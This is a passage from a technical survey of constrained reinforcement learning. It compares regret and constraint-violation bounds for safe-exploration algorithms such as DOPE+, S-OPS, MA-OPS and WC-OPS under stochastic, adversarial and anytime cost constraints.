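DOPE's proof contained a small error. The proof requires that the pessimistic costs never rise as data accumulate, because otherwise the program could become infeasible again after the baseline phase. The paper's formula allowed these costs to rise. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found the error and fixed it with a slightly larger bonus that cannot increase.

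Their own algorithm, DOPE+, uses smaller bonuses. DOPE allows for a variance of $H^2$ in the value of the next state at every step, or $H^3$ per episode. DOPE+ uses the fact, familiar from the sample bounds of section four, that these variances add up to much less, here at most $2H^2$. This reduces the main bonus from order $H$ to order $\sqrt H$ and the regret to

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{d}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{d^2}.$$

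If $d$ is proportional to $H$, the leading term is within a factor of $\sqrt S$ of the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. In a three-state test with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

The improvements also shorten the initial phase. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $d=1$, the bounds on the number of baseline episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, are 400 million for OptPess-LP, 20 million for DOPE and 2 million for DOPE+. All three bounds scale as $1/d^2$ for $d<1$, so halving the baseline's margin quadruples them.

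### Rewards that change arbitrarily

Stradi and colleagues let the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode, while the costs are random with fixed means. The agent sees rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visits, and its regret is measured against the single feasible policy with the highest total reward over all $K$ episodes. Solving a linear program fitted to past rewards works poorly here, because the rewards can change as soon as the agent adapts to them.

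Their algorithm, S-OPS, changes its policy gradually instead. After each episode it estimates the rewards from its observations, shifts the occupancy measure slightly towards state-action pairs with high estimated rewards, and moves the result to the nearest occupancy measure that meets the budget under optimistic costs. It then applies the mixing formula before running the policy. S-OPS has no separate baseline phase.

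They proved regret of order $\sqrt K/\min\{d,d^2\}$, which is worse than the stochastic bounds when $d<1$. Qian Zuo and Francesco Stradi's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, from October 2026, shows that the same algorithm achieves $\sqrt K/d$. An episode in which the agent may run the baseline loses at most $H\theta$ on that account, and the mixing formula gives

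$$H\theta=\frac{H}{d}\,(1-\theta)(w-b).$$

The estimated overspend $w-b$ is at most the total width of the confidence intervals along the path of $\hat\pi$. The agent runs $\hat\pi$, and so narrows those intervals, with probability $1-\theta$. The products $(1-\theta)(w-b)$ therefore add up to order $\sqrt K$ regardless of $d$. The original analysis added up $w-b$ without the factor $1-\theta$, then used the worst case $1-\theta\ge d/H$ to account for the missing factor, which introduced another $H/d$.

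### Looking for a better baseline first

A baseline's margin $d$ can fall far short of $\zeta$ merely because the operator has only an overcautious upper bound on its cost. MA-OPS, the algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, therefore begins with the safe search for a larger margin that section one mentioned. The search works as follows:

1. Find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and transitions that fit the data. This margin, $\bar\zeta$, is at least $\zeta$ with high probability.
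2. If $2d\ge\bar\zeta$, stop and keep the baseline.
3. Compute the same policy's margin under the least favourable costs and transitions, $\underline\zeta$. If $2\underline\zeta\ge\bar\zeta$, stop and make this policy the new baseline.
4. Otherwise mix the policy with the old baseline by the formula above. Toss the coin in each episode until the policy has run once, then update the estimates and return to step 1.

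Whichever way the search ends, the agent has a policy with a known margin of at least $\zeta/2$. It then runs S-OPS with that policy as its baseline for the remaining episodes.

The gap $\bar\zeta-\underline\zeta$ bounds the length of the search. The agent runs a new policy only when the stopping test has failed, so the gap exceeds $\zeta/2$ each time. These gaps are estimation errors, and the first $n$ of them add up to at most about $C\sqrt n$, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. So $n\zeta/2\le C\sqrt n$, which means the agent tries at most $4C^2/\zeta^2$ new policies and the gaps sum to at most $2C^2/\zeta$. Between two trials, the agent runs the old baseline $\theta/(1-\theta)=(w-b)/d$ times on average, which is at most the gap divided by $d$. In total, it runs the baseline at most about $2C^2/(d\zeta)$ times.

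The regret of MA-OPS is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{d\zeta},$$

leaving out $H$, $S$ and $A$. The small margin $d$ affects only the term that does not grow with $K$. The agent needs no advance knowledge of $\zeta$. By comparison, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), which treats the one-step problem with changing rewards, assumes that the agent starts with the policy of largest margin and knows its cost.

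### Finding a safe policy by trial and error

Two algorithms need no baseline in advance, but they can violate the constraints by a limited amount while they look for a safe policy or learn to satisfy the constraint. CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, uses two opposing learners. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weights toward the constraint with the least slack. The total slack grows by about $\zeta$ per episode, while the learners' total error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Once the slack clearly exceeds the error, CV-OPS runs S-OPS using the mixture of all the policies it has played as the baseline, which has a margin of at least $\zeta/2$.

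The search takes at most about $1/\zeta^4$ episodes for any $K$, and the total positive violation is of the same order. The size of this bound is probably due mostly to the analysis, since a learner without a logarithmic factor in its regret bound would shorten the search to about $1/\zeta^2$ episodes.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the other algorithm of Liu and colleagues, needs as input only a margin $d$ that some policy achieves, not the policy itself. It updates a Lagrange multiplier for a budget that starts much tighter than $b$, and the gap to $b$ shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt k$. Its regret is of order $\sqrt K/d$, and its net violation stays bounded as $K$ grows. The algorithm picks the best action at every step, so its policies are deterministic. In the fast/slow example it therefore cannot keep both positive violation and strong regret sublinear, for the same reason as OptDual-CMDP.

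The table gives the dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$ for margins below 1. The last column gives values at $K=10^6$, $\zeta=1/8$ and $d=1/64$, omitting constants, logarithms and problem size. SV-OPS is S-OPS without a baseline or mixing, so its policies satisfy the budget only under optimistic costs.

| Algorithm | Rewards | The agent knows | Regret | Violation | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
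| OptPess-LP | Stochastic | Safe policy, its cost | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | 0 | 68,096 |
| DOPE | Stochastic | Safe policy, its cost | $\sqrt K/d$ for large $K$ | 0 | 64,000 |
| DOPE+ | Stochastic | Safe policy, its cost | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | 0 | 68,096 |
| S-OPS, 2024 analysis | Arbitrary | Safe policy, its cost | $\sqrt K/d^2$ | 0 | 4,096,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | Arbitrary | Safe policy, bound on its cost | $\sqrt K/d$ | 0 | 64,000 |
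| MA-OPS | Arbitrary | Safe policy, bound on its cost | $\sqrt K/\zeta+1/(d\zeta)$ | 0 | 8,512 |
| CV-OPS | Arbitrary | That $\zeta>0$ | $\sqrt K/\zeta^2+1/\zeta^4$ | $1/\zeta^4$, positive | 68,096 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Stochastic | A margin $d$ that some policy has | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | Bounded, net | 68,096 |
| SV-OPS | Arbitrary | That a feasible policy exists | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, positive | 1,000 |

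With one step per episode, an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, or a million in total, so the 2024 bound for S-OPS is vacuous in this example. MA-OPS improves on the 2026 bound by a factor of nearly $\zeta/d=8$, because its search adds only 512 to its bound. CV-OPS and DOPE+ have the same figure only because $\zeta^2=d$ here. The violation bound for CV-OPS is 4,096. Combining CV-OPS with the 2026 analysis of S-OPS should reduce its leading term to $\sqrt K/\zeta$.

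The omitted factors can be large. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound on the length of the MA-OPS search is $1/(d\zeta)$ multiplied by 20 million. The advantage over S-OPS also depends on $K$, since an agent with only a few thousand episodes may still be searching when they run out.

### Why a small margin costs reward

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on $\sqrt K/\zeta+1/(d\zeta)$ in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Each term comes from a pair of one-step problems that the agent cannot tell apart quickly enough. Every problem has three actions and a budget of 1/2, and the baseline action has cost $1/2-d$.

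The $\sqrt K/\zeta$ lower bound uses two problems that differ only in the cost of the most rewarding action, which is $1/2$ in the first and $1/2+\epsilon$ in the second, with $\epsilon=1/(8\sqrt K)$. This action earns 1 and the other two earn $1/2$. One of those two is the baseline, and the other costs $1/2-\zeta$. In the second problem, the agent has to play the other two actions with probability at least $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\zeta)$ in every episode to offset the excess cost. But $K$ observations are too few to detect a difference of $\epsilon$ reliably, so with constant probability the agent plays them just as often in the first problem, where it doesn't need to.

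With $K=10^6$ and $\zeta=1/8$, the excess is $\epsilon=0.000125$, and the agent must replace the best action with the safer one in about one of every thousand episodes. It loses 0.5 in reward each time, or about 500 in total. Halving $\zeta$ doubles this loss, because the safer action then offsets less of the excess each time.

Stradi and colleagues had already proved the $\sqrt K/\zeta$ bound for every algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$, which includes CV-OPS. An agent that always played the most rewarding action would have no regret in the first problem but would exceed the budget by $K\epsilon=\sqrt K/8$ in the second. SV-OPS and the optimistic linear programs of the previous section allow this much violation, which explains how their regret can be independent of $\zeta$.

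For $1/(d\zeta)$, the baseline earns nothing and the other two actions earn 1 each. One of them costs $1/2-\zeta$ and the other $1/2+2\zeta$, and the two problems differ in which is which. Let $p$ be the total probability of playing either of the two. A policy's costs in the two problems add up to $1-2d+(\zeta+2d)p$. If it is safe in both, the sum is at most 1, so

$$p\le\frac{2d}{\zeta+2d}\le\frac{2d}{\zeta}.$$

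Each play of an unknown action gives information of order $\zeta^2$ about which problem the agent faces, so an episode gives at most order $d\zeta$. The agent needs on the order of $1/(d\zeta)$ episodes before it can safely favour either action, and until then it loses at least 2/3 per episode.

This term exceeds $\sqrt K/\zeta$ only when $d<1/\sqrt K$, which in the example above is a margin below 0.001. With $d=0.0001$, the search term would be 80,000 and the leading term would still be 8,000, while the S-OPS bound of $\sqrt K/d$ would be ten million, which is vacuous.

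An earlier lower bound for one-step problems with stochastic rewards contains the term $1/d^2$. According to Zuo and Stradi, a 2025 version by Pacchiano and co-authors multiplies this term by $1-r_b$, where $r_b$ is the baseline's average reward. The factor is there because waiting loses little reward when the baseline earns nearly the maximum of 1. The construction behind the term has $d=\zeta$, so the baseline already has the largest possible margin. By the waiting argument, each episode then gives information of order $d^2$, so the wait lasts on the order of $1/d^2$ episodes. The bound doesn't show that $1/d^2$ is unavoidable when some policy has a larger margin than the baseline, and MA-OPS achieves the smaller $1/(d\zeta)$ in that case.

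### Stochastic rewards after MA-OPS

The lower bounds also hold for stochastic rewards, since the rewards in both constructions never change. The guarantee for MA-OPS holds for stochastic rewards too, because they are a special case of arbitrary rewards and realised and expected regret differ by only order $\sqrt K$. The dependence of the worst-case regret on $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$ is therefore known up to logarithmic factors for both kinds of reward.

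The dependence on the horizon $H$ and the number of states $S$ is still open. With these factors included, the leading term is $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ for MA-OPS and $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ for DOPE+. DOPE+ has the smaller bound if $\zeta/d<\sqrt H$, for example if the baseline's margin is more than a tenth of the largest margin and episodes last 100 steps. An agent could use the policy found by the MA-OPS search as the baseline for DOPE+, which would probably achieve $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ plus a term of order $1/(d\zeta)$. Neither paper analyses this combination, and DOPE+ would first have to be adapted to use an upper bound on the baseline's cost instead of the exact value.

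Even that would probably not be optimal. The mixture of all policies that a zero-violation learner plays is strictly feasible, so the sample lower bound for strict feasibility also implies a lower bound on regret. If the conversion to episodes in section four is right, regret is at least of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}/\zeta$, which leaves a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, or about 45 for 100 steps and 20 states.

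The worst case may also be a poor guide to a particular problem. The construction for $\sqrt K/\zeta$ depends on an action whose cost lies within $1/(8\sqrt K)$ of the budget, a distance that shrinks as the agent collects more data. In a fixed problem with stochastic rewards, the agent would eventually learn whether such an action exceeds the budget. Zuo and Stradi mention a 2019 result by Amani and co-authors for linear bandits with a limit on each action. It gives a sharper regret bound when the best action has a known positive margin. None of the CMDP bounds in the table uses such gaps.

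## Adversarial and sample-path constraints

In the previous section, rewards could change arbitrarily from episode to episode, but costs had fixed means that the agent could learn by averaging. Some costs have no stable mean. For example, putting a computer's processor to sleep saves power but delays the user whenever an interrupt arrives during the sleep, and the rate of interrupts depends on what the user is doing. We call such costs adversarial if we assume nothing about how they change, although they need not come from anyone hostile.

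The natural benchmark is the best fixed policy that would have kept the average cost within the budget over the sequence of episodes that occurred. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in general no learner can match this benchmark while keeping its own average cost within the budget. A sample-path constraint, in their sense, limits the average of the realised costs over one long run, and single episodes may exceed it. (The next section covers budgets that must hold on every trajectory.)

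### The game and its benchmark

Their model is a repeated game. In each round the learner picks an action and, at the same time, an opponent called Nature picks the conditions. The two choices together determine the reward and the cost. Their counterexample has two actions and two conditions, which we can rescale so that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1:

| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
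| Go | earns 1, costs 0 | earns 1, costs 1 |
| Wait | earns 0.5, costs 0 | earns 0, costs 0 |

The average cost must not exceed 0.5. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the rounds is hard. A learner who knew $q$ in advance and played "go" with a fixed probability $p$ would have an average cost of $pq$. If $q\le 1/2$, it could always go and earn 1. Otherwise it would choose $p=1/(2q)$, so the benchmark is

$$V^*(q)=\begin{cases}1 & q\le 1/2,\\[2pt] \dfrac34+\dfrac1{4q}-\dfrac q2 & q>1/2.\end{cases}$$

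Nature can keep the learner below $V^*$ by playing hard rounds until the learner's overall share of "go" is at most 3/4, then playing an equal number of easy rounds, and repeating. Each run of hard rounds must end, because in an endless run the learner could meet the budget only by lowering that share towards 1/2.

At the end of each cycle, half of all rounds so far were hard, so the benchmark is 1. The learner had waited in at least a quarter of the rounds before the easy stretch began, and that stretch at most doubled the length of the run. It has therefore waited in at least an eighth of all rounds, for a reward of at most 0.5 each, so its average reward is at most 15/16. This shortfall of at least 1/16 recurs at the end of every cycle, so regret grows linearly. A learner that avoids it by continuing to go in the hard rounds exceeds the budget by a constant amount per round.

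The game is a CMDP with one state and one step per episode, so the result also rules out achieving both sublinear regret and sublinear violation in general CMDPs.

### Spending before the future is known

Nature's strategy relies on the budget holding throughout an open-ended run. If the run has a known length $K$ and the budget applies only to the final total, the learner can do better by going until it has met $K/2$ hard rounds and then waiting. This earns the full benchmark whenever $q\le 1/2$. Vanishing regret is still impossible, as the following two futures show.

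Let the first $K/2$ rounds be hard, and suppose the learner goes in a fraction $x$ of them. In the second half, either every round is easy or each round is hard with probability 1/2. The learner cannot tell these two cases apart during the first half, so $x$ is the same in both.

- If the second half is easy, the benchmark always goes and earns 1. The learner earns at most $(1+x)/2$ and loses $(1-x)/2$ per round.
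- If the second half is mixed, then $q=3/4$ and the benchmark earns 17/24. For $x\ge 1/2$, the learner can afford to go in at most a share $2(1-x)$ of the remaining rounds. Its average reward is then at most $7/8-x/4$, and it loses at least $x/4-1/6$ per round.

The larger of these losses is smallest at $x=8/9$, where both are 1/18. Every learner that meets the budget therefore loses at least 1/18 per round in one of the two futures.

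This happens because the value of saved budget depends on future rounds. In the hard half, one unit of budget yields one unit of reward. If the learner saves that unit, it yields nothing in the easy future, where "go" uses no budget. In the mixed future it yields 1.5 units of reward, because "go" uses 0.5 units of budget on average there and earns 0.75 more than "wait". The benchmark doesn't have this problem because it is computed from the whole sequence.

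Mannor and colleagues also found that a learner in their game can attain the convex hull of $V^*$, the largest convex function that never exceeds $V^*$. In the example, this is the straight line $1-q/2$, which is 0.75 at $q=1/2$, where the benchmark is 1. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee a higher continuous function of $q$.

Their explicit strategy uses calibrated forecasts. Before each round, the learner forecasts the probability that the round will be hard and plays the best mixture of actions that would meet the budget if the forecast were right. Calibration means that about 70% of the rounds with a forecast of 0.7 are hard, and likewise for every other value. The learner then meets the budget and earns about $V^*(q)$ over the rounds with forecast $q$. Averaging over all forecasts gives at least the convex hull of $V^*$. They knew of no computationally efficient algorithm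 for producing calibrated forecasts in general.

### Rewards that change under fixed costs

The difficulty disappears if the learner's actions alone determine the cost. The set of policies that meet the budget is then the same whatever Nature does, and each policy's reward is linear in Nature's frequencies. The benchmark is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. It equals its own convex hull, so the learner can attain it. This is why the algorithms of the previous section could handle adversarial rewards.

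*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) keeps the costs stochastic because of the impossibility result. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but sees all rewards and costs at the end of each episode. It solves a penalised problem under the most favourable transition model that fits the data and changes its policy gradually. In the notation used here, regret and net violation are both of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$.

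### A benchmark that is safe in every episode

When costs are adversarial, we can require the benchmark to meet the budget in every episode instead of on average. The learner then doesn't need to save budget for later episodes, since following the benchmark never exceeds the budget in any episode. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, prove regret and net violation of order $\sqrt K$ against this benchmark if some policy stays under the budget by a large enough margin in every episode.

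The benchmark can be weaker than the guarantee from calibrated forecasts. In the game, the benchmark policy must be safe in hard rounds, so it goes with probability at most 1/2 and earns 0.625 when half the rounds are hard, while calibrated forecasts guarantee 0.75. Its value never exceeds the convex hull of $V^*$, because it is a maximum of linear functions, and therefore convex, and lies below $V^*$.

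*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced an intermediate benchmark for online convex optimisation, which must meet the budget over every window of a given length. A window of one round gives the every-round benchmark, and a window as long as the run gives the benchmark of Mannor and colleagues.

### A fraction of the optimum

Another option is to keep the stronger benchmark and guarantee only a fraction of its reward. The fraction depends on the largest margin that a single policy keeps in every episode,

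$$\zeta_{\min}=\max_\pi\min_k\big(b-V_{c,k}^\pi\big),$$

where $V_{c,k}^\pi$ is the cost of $\pi$ in episode $k$. As in the previous section, we can mix any target policy with the policy that attains this margin. The target exceeds the budget by at most $H$ in any episode, so the mixture is safe in every episode if the target has weight $\zeta_{\min}/(H+\zeta_{\min})$. Since rewards are non-negative, the mixture earns at least this fraction of the target's reward. A learner that keeps up with every policy that is safe in all episodes therefore earns at least this fraction of the optimum, up to a term that grows more slowly than $K$.

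This fraction, called a competitive ratio, is often small. A margin of a tenth of the horizon guarantees only 1/11 of the optimal reward. The bound is pessimistic in the game, where "wait" has margin 0.5 and "go" never exceeds the budget by more than 0.5. Replacing $H$ with 0.5 in the argument guarantees half of the benchmark, or a reward of 0.5 when half the rounds are hard. The mixture used in the argument earns 0.625 in that case.

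### Costs that change slowly

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let rewards, costs and transitions all change, but limit the total change. Their variation budget $B$ adds up how much these quantities, and the optimal policy, move from each episode to the next. The algorithm discards its old data at regular intervals, so that its estimates don't mix very different periods, and uses a Lagrange multiplier. For finitely many states and actions, regret and net violation are both of order

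$$\frac{S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/2}}{\zeta}\,K^{2/3}B^{1/3}.$$

This requires a known $\zeta$ such that in each episode some policy, possibly a different one each time, has a margin of at least $\zeta$. If the environment changes a fixed number of times, $B$ stays constant and the bound grows as $K^{2/3}$. If the environment changes by a constant amount in every episode, $B$ is proportional to $K$ and the bound is vacuous.

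This result avoids the impossibility theorem because Ding and Lavaei use a different benchmark, the best policy for each episode under that episode's own budget. This benchmark may change its policy between episodes, but it may not move budget from one episode to another. In the easy future above, it goes half the time in the first half and always in the second, so it earns 0.75 on average instead of 1. Slow change alone does not explain the result, since the easy future has only one switch and the loss of 1/18 per round already takes it into account. The limit on variation gives the learner time to follow the benchmark.

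Ding and Lavaei's method requires the total variation of the costs and transitions to be known, with or without a margin. Without a margin, it also requires the variation within each period between restarts, and the guarantees then trade off from regret $K^{2/3}$ with violation $K^{5/6}$ to $K^{3/4}$ for both. In *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023) place a 2023 model-free method by Honghao Wei and co-authors in the same class of results, which do not cover arbitrary changes.

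### Algorithms that are not told which case holds

An operator may not know whether costs are stochastic or adversarial. Germano and colleagues gave the first CMDP algorithm with guarantees in both cases, known as "best of both worlds" guarantees. Their primal-dual method keeps each multiplier between 0 and $K^{1/4}$. The learners that update the policy and the multipliers can both handle objectives that change arbitrarily, so the algorithm doesn't have to detect which case applies.

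The regret bound grows with the largest multiplier, which has to stay small even though the algorithm isn't given the margin. The proof relies on both learners having small regret over every stretch of consecutive episodes. If the multiplier stayed very high during some stretch, the policy learner could have gained a lot by running the safest policy there. Its small regret on that stretch therefore means that its own policies were well under budget, which would have made the multiplier fall. A bound on regret over the whole run would not be enough, because a good stretch could offset a bad one. With $m$ budgets, the argument keeps the sum of the multipliers below $20mH^2/\zeta^2$.

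When costs are stochastic, regret and net violation are of order $\sqrt K/\zeta^2$. When they are adversarial, $\zeta_{\min}$ replaces $\zeta$, violation is of the same order, and the reward is about the fraction $\zeta_{\min}/(H+\zeta_{\min})$ of the optimum. Both results require

$$\zeta\ \ge\ H\sqrt{20m}\;K^{-1/8},$$

which says that the bound on the multipliers must lie below the cap of $K^{1/4}$. This is a demanding condition. With one budget and a margin of a tenth of the horizon, it holds only after $1.6\times10^{13}$ episodes. Below that number, the cap itself limits the multipliers, and the bounds for stochastic costs become $K^{3/4}$. For adversarial costs, Germano and colleagues then guarantee no fraction of the optimum.

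Their algorithm needs the rewards and costs of all states and actions after each episode, and it solves a convex problem before the next one. The 2024 algorithm of Stradi and colleagues uses only the rewards and costs observed along its own path and updates the policy state by state. To recover quickly from a bad stretch, it mixes a small uniform component into the action weights at each update, which keeps every action's probability from getting too close to zero. The rates are the same, but the constant 20 becomes 112, which raises the number of episodes in the example to $1.6\times10^{16}$. When the margin is too small for the condition, the algorithm still guarantees regret and violation of order $K^{3/4}$, with regret measured against the benchmark that is safe in every episode.

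### Rates without the margin

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, remove the margin from these bounds by dropping the multipliers. Their algorithm, WC-OPS, estimates each cost and uses only policies that look safe under the estimates. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies the one-step problem, explains that this approach is difficult because the set of allowed policies must contain the benchmark in every round, or regret grows, but must not be so large that violation grows.

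WC-OPS balances these requirements by adjusting the weight it gives to new data. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, an ordinary average gives the latest cost a weight of $1/n$, while WC-OPS uses $(1+\Gamma)/n$. In episode $k$, $\Gamma$ is the amount by which the violation so far exceeds a threshold of order $\sqrt k$, up to a cap. If costs are stochastic, the violation stays below the threshold with high probability, so $\Gamma=0$ and the algorithm uses ordinary averages and optimistic bonuses. If costs shift and the violation builds up past the threshold, $\Gamma$ grows and the estimates follow recent costs more closely. For example, after 10,000 visits a new observation has weight 0.0001 if $\Gamma=0$ and 0.01 if $\Gamma=99$.

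The table compares the three algorithms, leaving out $H$, $S$, $A$ and logarithms.

| | Germano and colleagues | Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Stradi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | All rewards and costs | Visited pairs only | Visited pairs only |
| Stochastic costs: regret | $\min\{\sqrt K/\zeta^2,\,K^{3/4}\}$ | $\min\{\sqrt K/\zeta^2,\,K^{3/4}\}$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Stochastic costs: violation | Same, net | Same, net | $\sqrt K$, positive |
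| Adversarial costs: net violation | $\sqrt K/\zeta_{\min}^2$ | $\sqrt K/\zeta_{\min}^2$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Adversarial costs: share of optimum | $\zeta_{\min}/(H+\zeta_{\min})$ | Order $\zeta_{\min}/(H+\zeta_{\min})$ | $\rho/(1+\rho)$ |
| Work per episode | Convex problem | State by state | Convex problem |

In a synthetic test with stochastic costs, WC-OPS had about the same regret as the optimistic linear program of Efroni and colleagues but clearly less constraint violation.

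The $\rho$ in the last column is a stricter margin than $\zeta_{\min}$. It is the amount by which a policy stays under budget at the worst state-action pair it visits, in the worst episode. If every route to a goal includes one high-cost step, $\rho$ can be zero even though the total cost is far below the budget. The theorem then gives no guarantee on reward, although its violation bound still holds.

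The 2025 paper requires a stricter margin but measures the fraction against the best unconstrained policy. This is probably not an advantage over the older algorithms. The mixing argument above doesn't assume that the target policy is feasible, so it should also give them the fraction $\zeta_{\min}/(H+\zeta_{\min})$ of the unconstrained optimum. The clear improvements are the $\sqrt K$ rates without a margin and the bound on positive violation. For one-step problems with adversarial rewards and costs, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* still gives the best known fraction, $\rho/(1+\rho)$.

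## Constraints on every step and every trajectory

All the budgets so far limit an expected or average total, so a policy can offset a costly step with cheap steps and a costly run with cheap runs. Three stronger requirements restrict this offsetting:

- A per-step constraint limits the cost of each action, so that $c_h(s_h,a_h)\le\bar c$ at every step.
- An anytime constraint limits the accumulated cost at every moment of every run that can occur, so that $\Pr_\pi\big[\sum_{i=1}^{h}c_i\le b\ \text{for all }h\le H\big]=1$.
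- A time-indexed constraint gives each step its own budget for expected cost, so that $\mathbb E_\pi[c_h(s_h,a_h)]\le b_h$ for $h=1,\dots,H$.

In the fast/slow example, a per-step limit of 0.25 rules out fast, which costs 1, so the best reward falls from 0.55 to 0.4. An anytime budget of 0.25 has the same effect. A time-indexed budget of 0.25 changes nothing because the episode has only one step. It would matter in an episode of two such steps with a total budget of 0.5. A policy that plays fast half the time in the first step and never in the second meets the total budget, but its expected cost of 0.5 on the first step exceeds a limit of 0.25.

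### Deleting actions and adding budgets

If we know the costs, we can enforce a per-step constraint by deleting every action that costs more than $\bar c$. This leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions in some states, as Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021). Backward induction then finds a deterministic policy that is optimal for every starting distribution.

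Deleting actions takes more care when a low-cost action can lead to an unsafe state. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) handle this in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* by working backwards. Let $\mathcal U_H$ be the set of unsafe states. A state belongs to $\mathcal U_h$ if it belongs to $\mathcal U_{h+1}$, or if every action there has a positive probability of leading into $\mathcal U_{h+1}$. At step $h$ the agent may use only actions that cannot lead into $\mathcal U_{h+1}$. For example, a car too close to a wall to stop in time is in one of these sets before it hits the wall. The calculation depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are.

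Time-indexed constraints stay within the theory of section two. Each one is linear in the occupancy measure,

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b_h ,$$

so linear programming and strong duality still apply, with $H$ budgets instead of one. An optimal policy may have to randomise in up to $H$ combinations of state and step. The Slater margin can also vanish more easily, because one policy must have slack at every step at once. If every policy costs exactly $b_7$ at step 7, the margin is zero however much slack the total leaves. Bounds that grow with the number of budgets pick up a factor of $H$, although this is probably too pessimistic, since each budget now covers a cost of at most 1 instead of $H$.

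Amani and colleagues also study a stricter version, in which the expected cost of the agent's randomised choice must stay below $\bar c$ in every state. The states then don't share a budget, so Bellman's principle holds again. Backward induction solves a small linear program in each state, and the resulting policy mixes at most two actions there. In the fast/slow example, this version again allows 0.55.

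### Budgets that every run must meet

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate anytime constraints with a car that must not run out of fuel. Because refuelling counts as a negative cost, the budget must hold throughout the route, not only at the end.

A policy that looks only at the current state can do arbitrarily badly when every trajectory must stay within the budget. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between fast, which has reward 1 and cost 1, and slow, which has reward 0 and cost 0. An agent that remembers the first cost can play fast whenever that cost was 0, for an average reward of 0.5. An agent that does not remember it must always play slow, for a reward of 0, because fast would exceed the budget whenever the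 first cost was 1.

Randomising does not help the agent. A randomised policy is feasible only if every action it might choose is feasible, so the agent can do at least as well by always taking the best of those actions.

The problem is nevertheless much harder than a CMDP. Strong duality held in section two because the best reward was a concave function of the budget. Under an anytime constraint, this function can be a step function. In the fast/slow example, it is 0.4 for every budget below 1 and jumps to 1 at a budget of 1, which linear programming cannot reproduce.

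McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, as a special case. At step $i$ the agent takes or leaves item $i$, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The problem is therefore NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the optimal reward unless P = NP.

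*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the same encoding for chance constraints, which allow the discounted total to exceed the budget with a small probability. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under these constraints too, even if the transitions are known and deterministic.

### Adding the spent budget to the state

The multiplier method of section two enlarged the state with prices. For an anytime constraint, the agent adds the amount it has spent. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm has three steps:

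1. Starting from the initial state with nothing spent, list every pair of state and spent cost that the agent can reach through actions that cannot break the budget immediately.
2. In each pair, allow only those actions.
3. Solve the enlarged problem by backward induction, with value $-\infty$ for pairs where no action is allowed.

The computation takes on the order of $HS^2AnD$ operations, where $n$ is the number of possible costs per action and $D$ is the number of possible cost totals. If fuel is measured in whole litres and a car has a 50-litre tank, $D$ is at most 51. If the costs of successive steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, $D$ doubles with every step. In an experiment with random costs, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

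A standard algorithm also needs $D$ times as many samples to learn the enlarged problem. This factor is probably avoidable, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the amount spent, so an algorithm could pool its data across spending levels.

When costs have many decimal places, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$. The rounding errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over an episode, so the resulting policy achieves at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ on any run. With one budget and non-negative costs, the computation grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the method solved a 100-step problem in about two seconds.

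Running the same method with the budget $b-\varepsilon$ removes the overspending, but the reward can fall by far more than $\varepsilon$ because of the jumps. In the fast/slow example with a budget of exactly 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the reward drops from 1 to 0.4.

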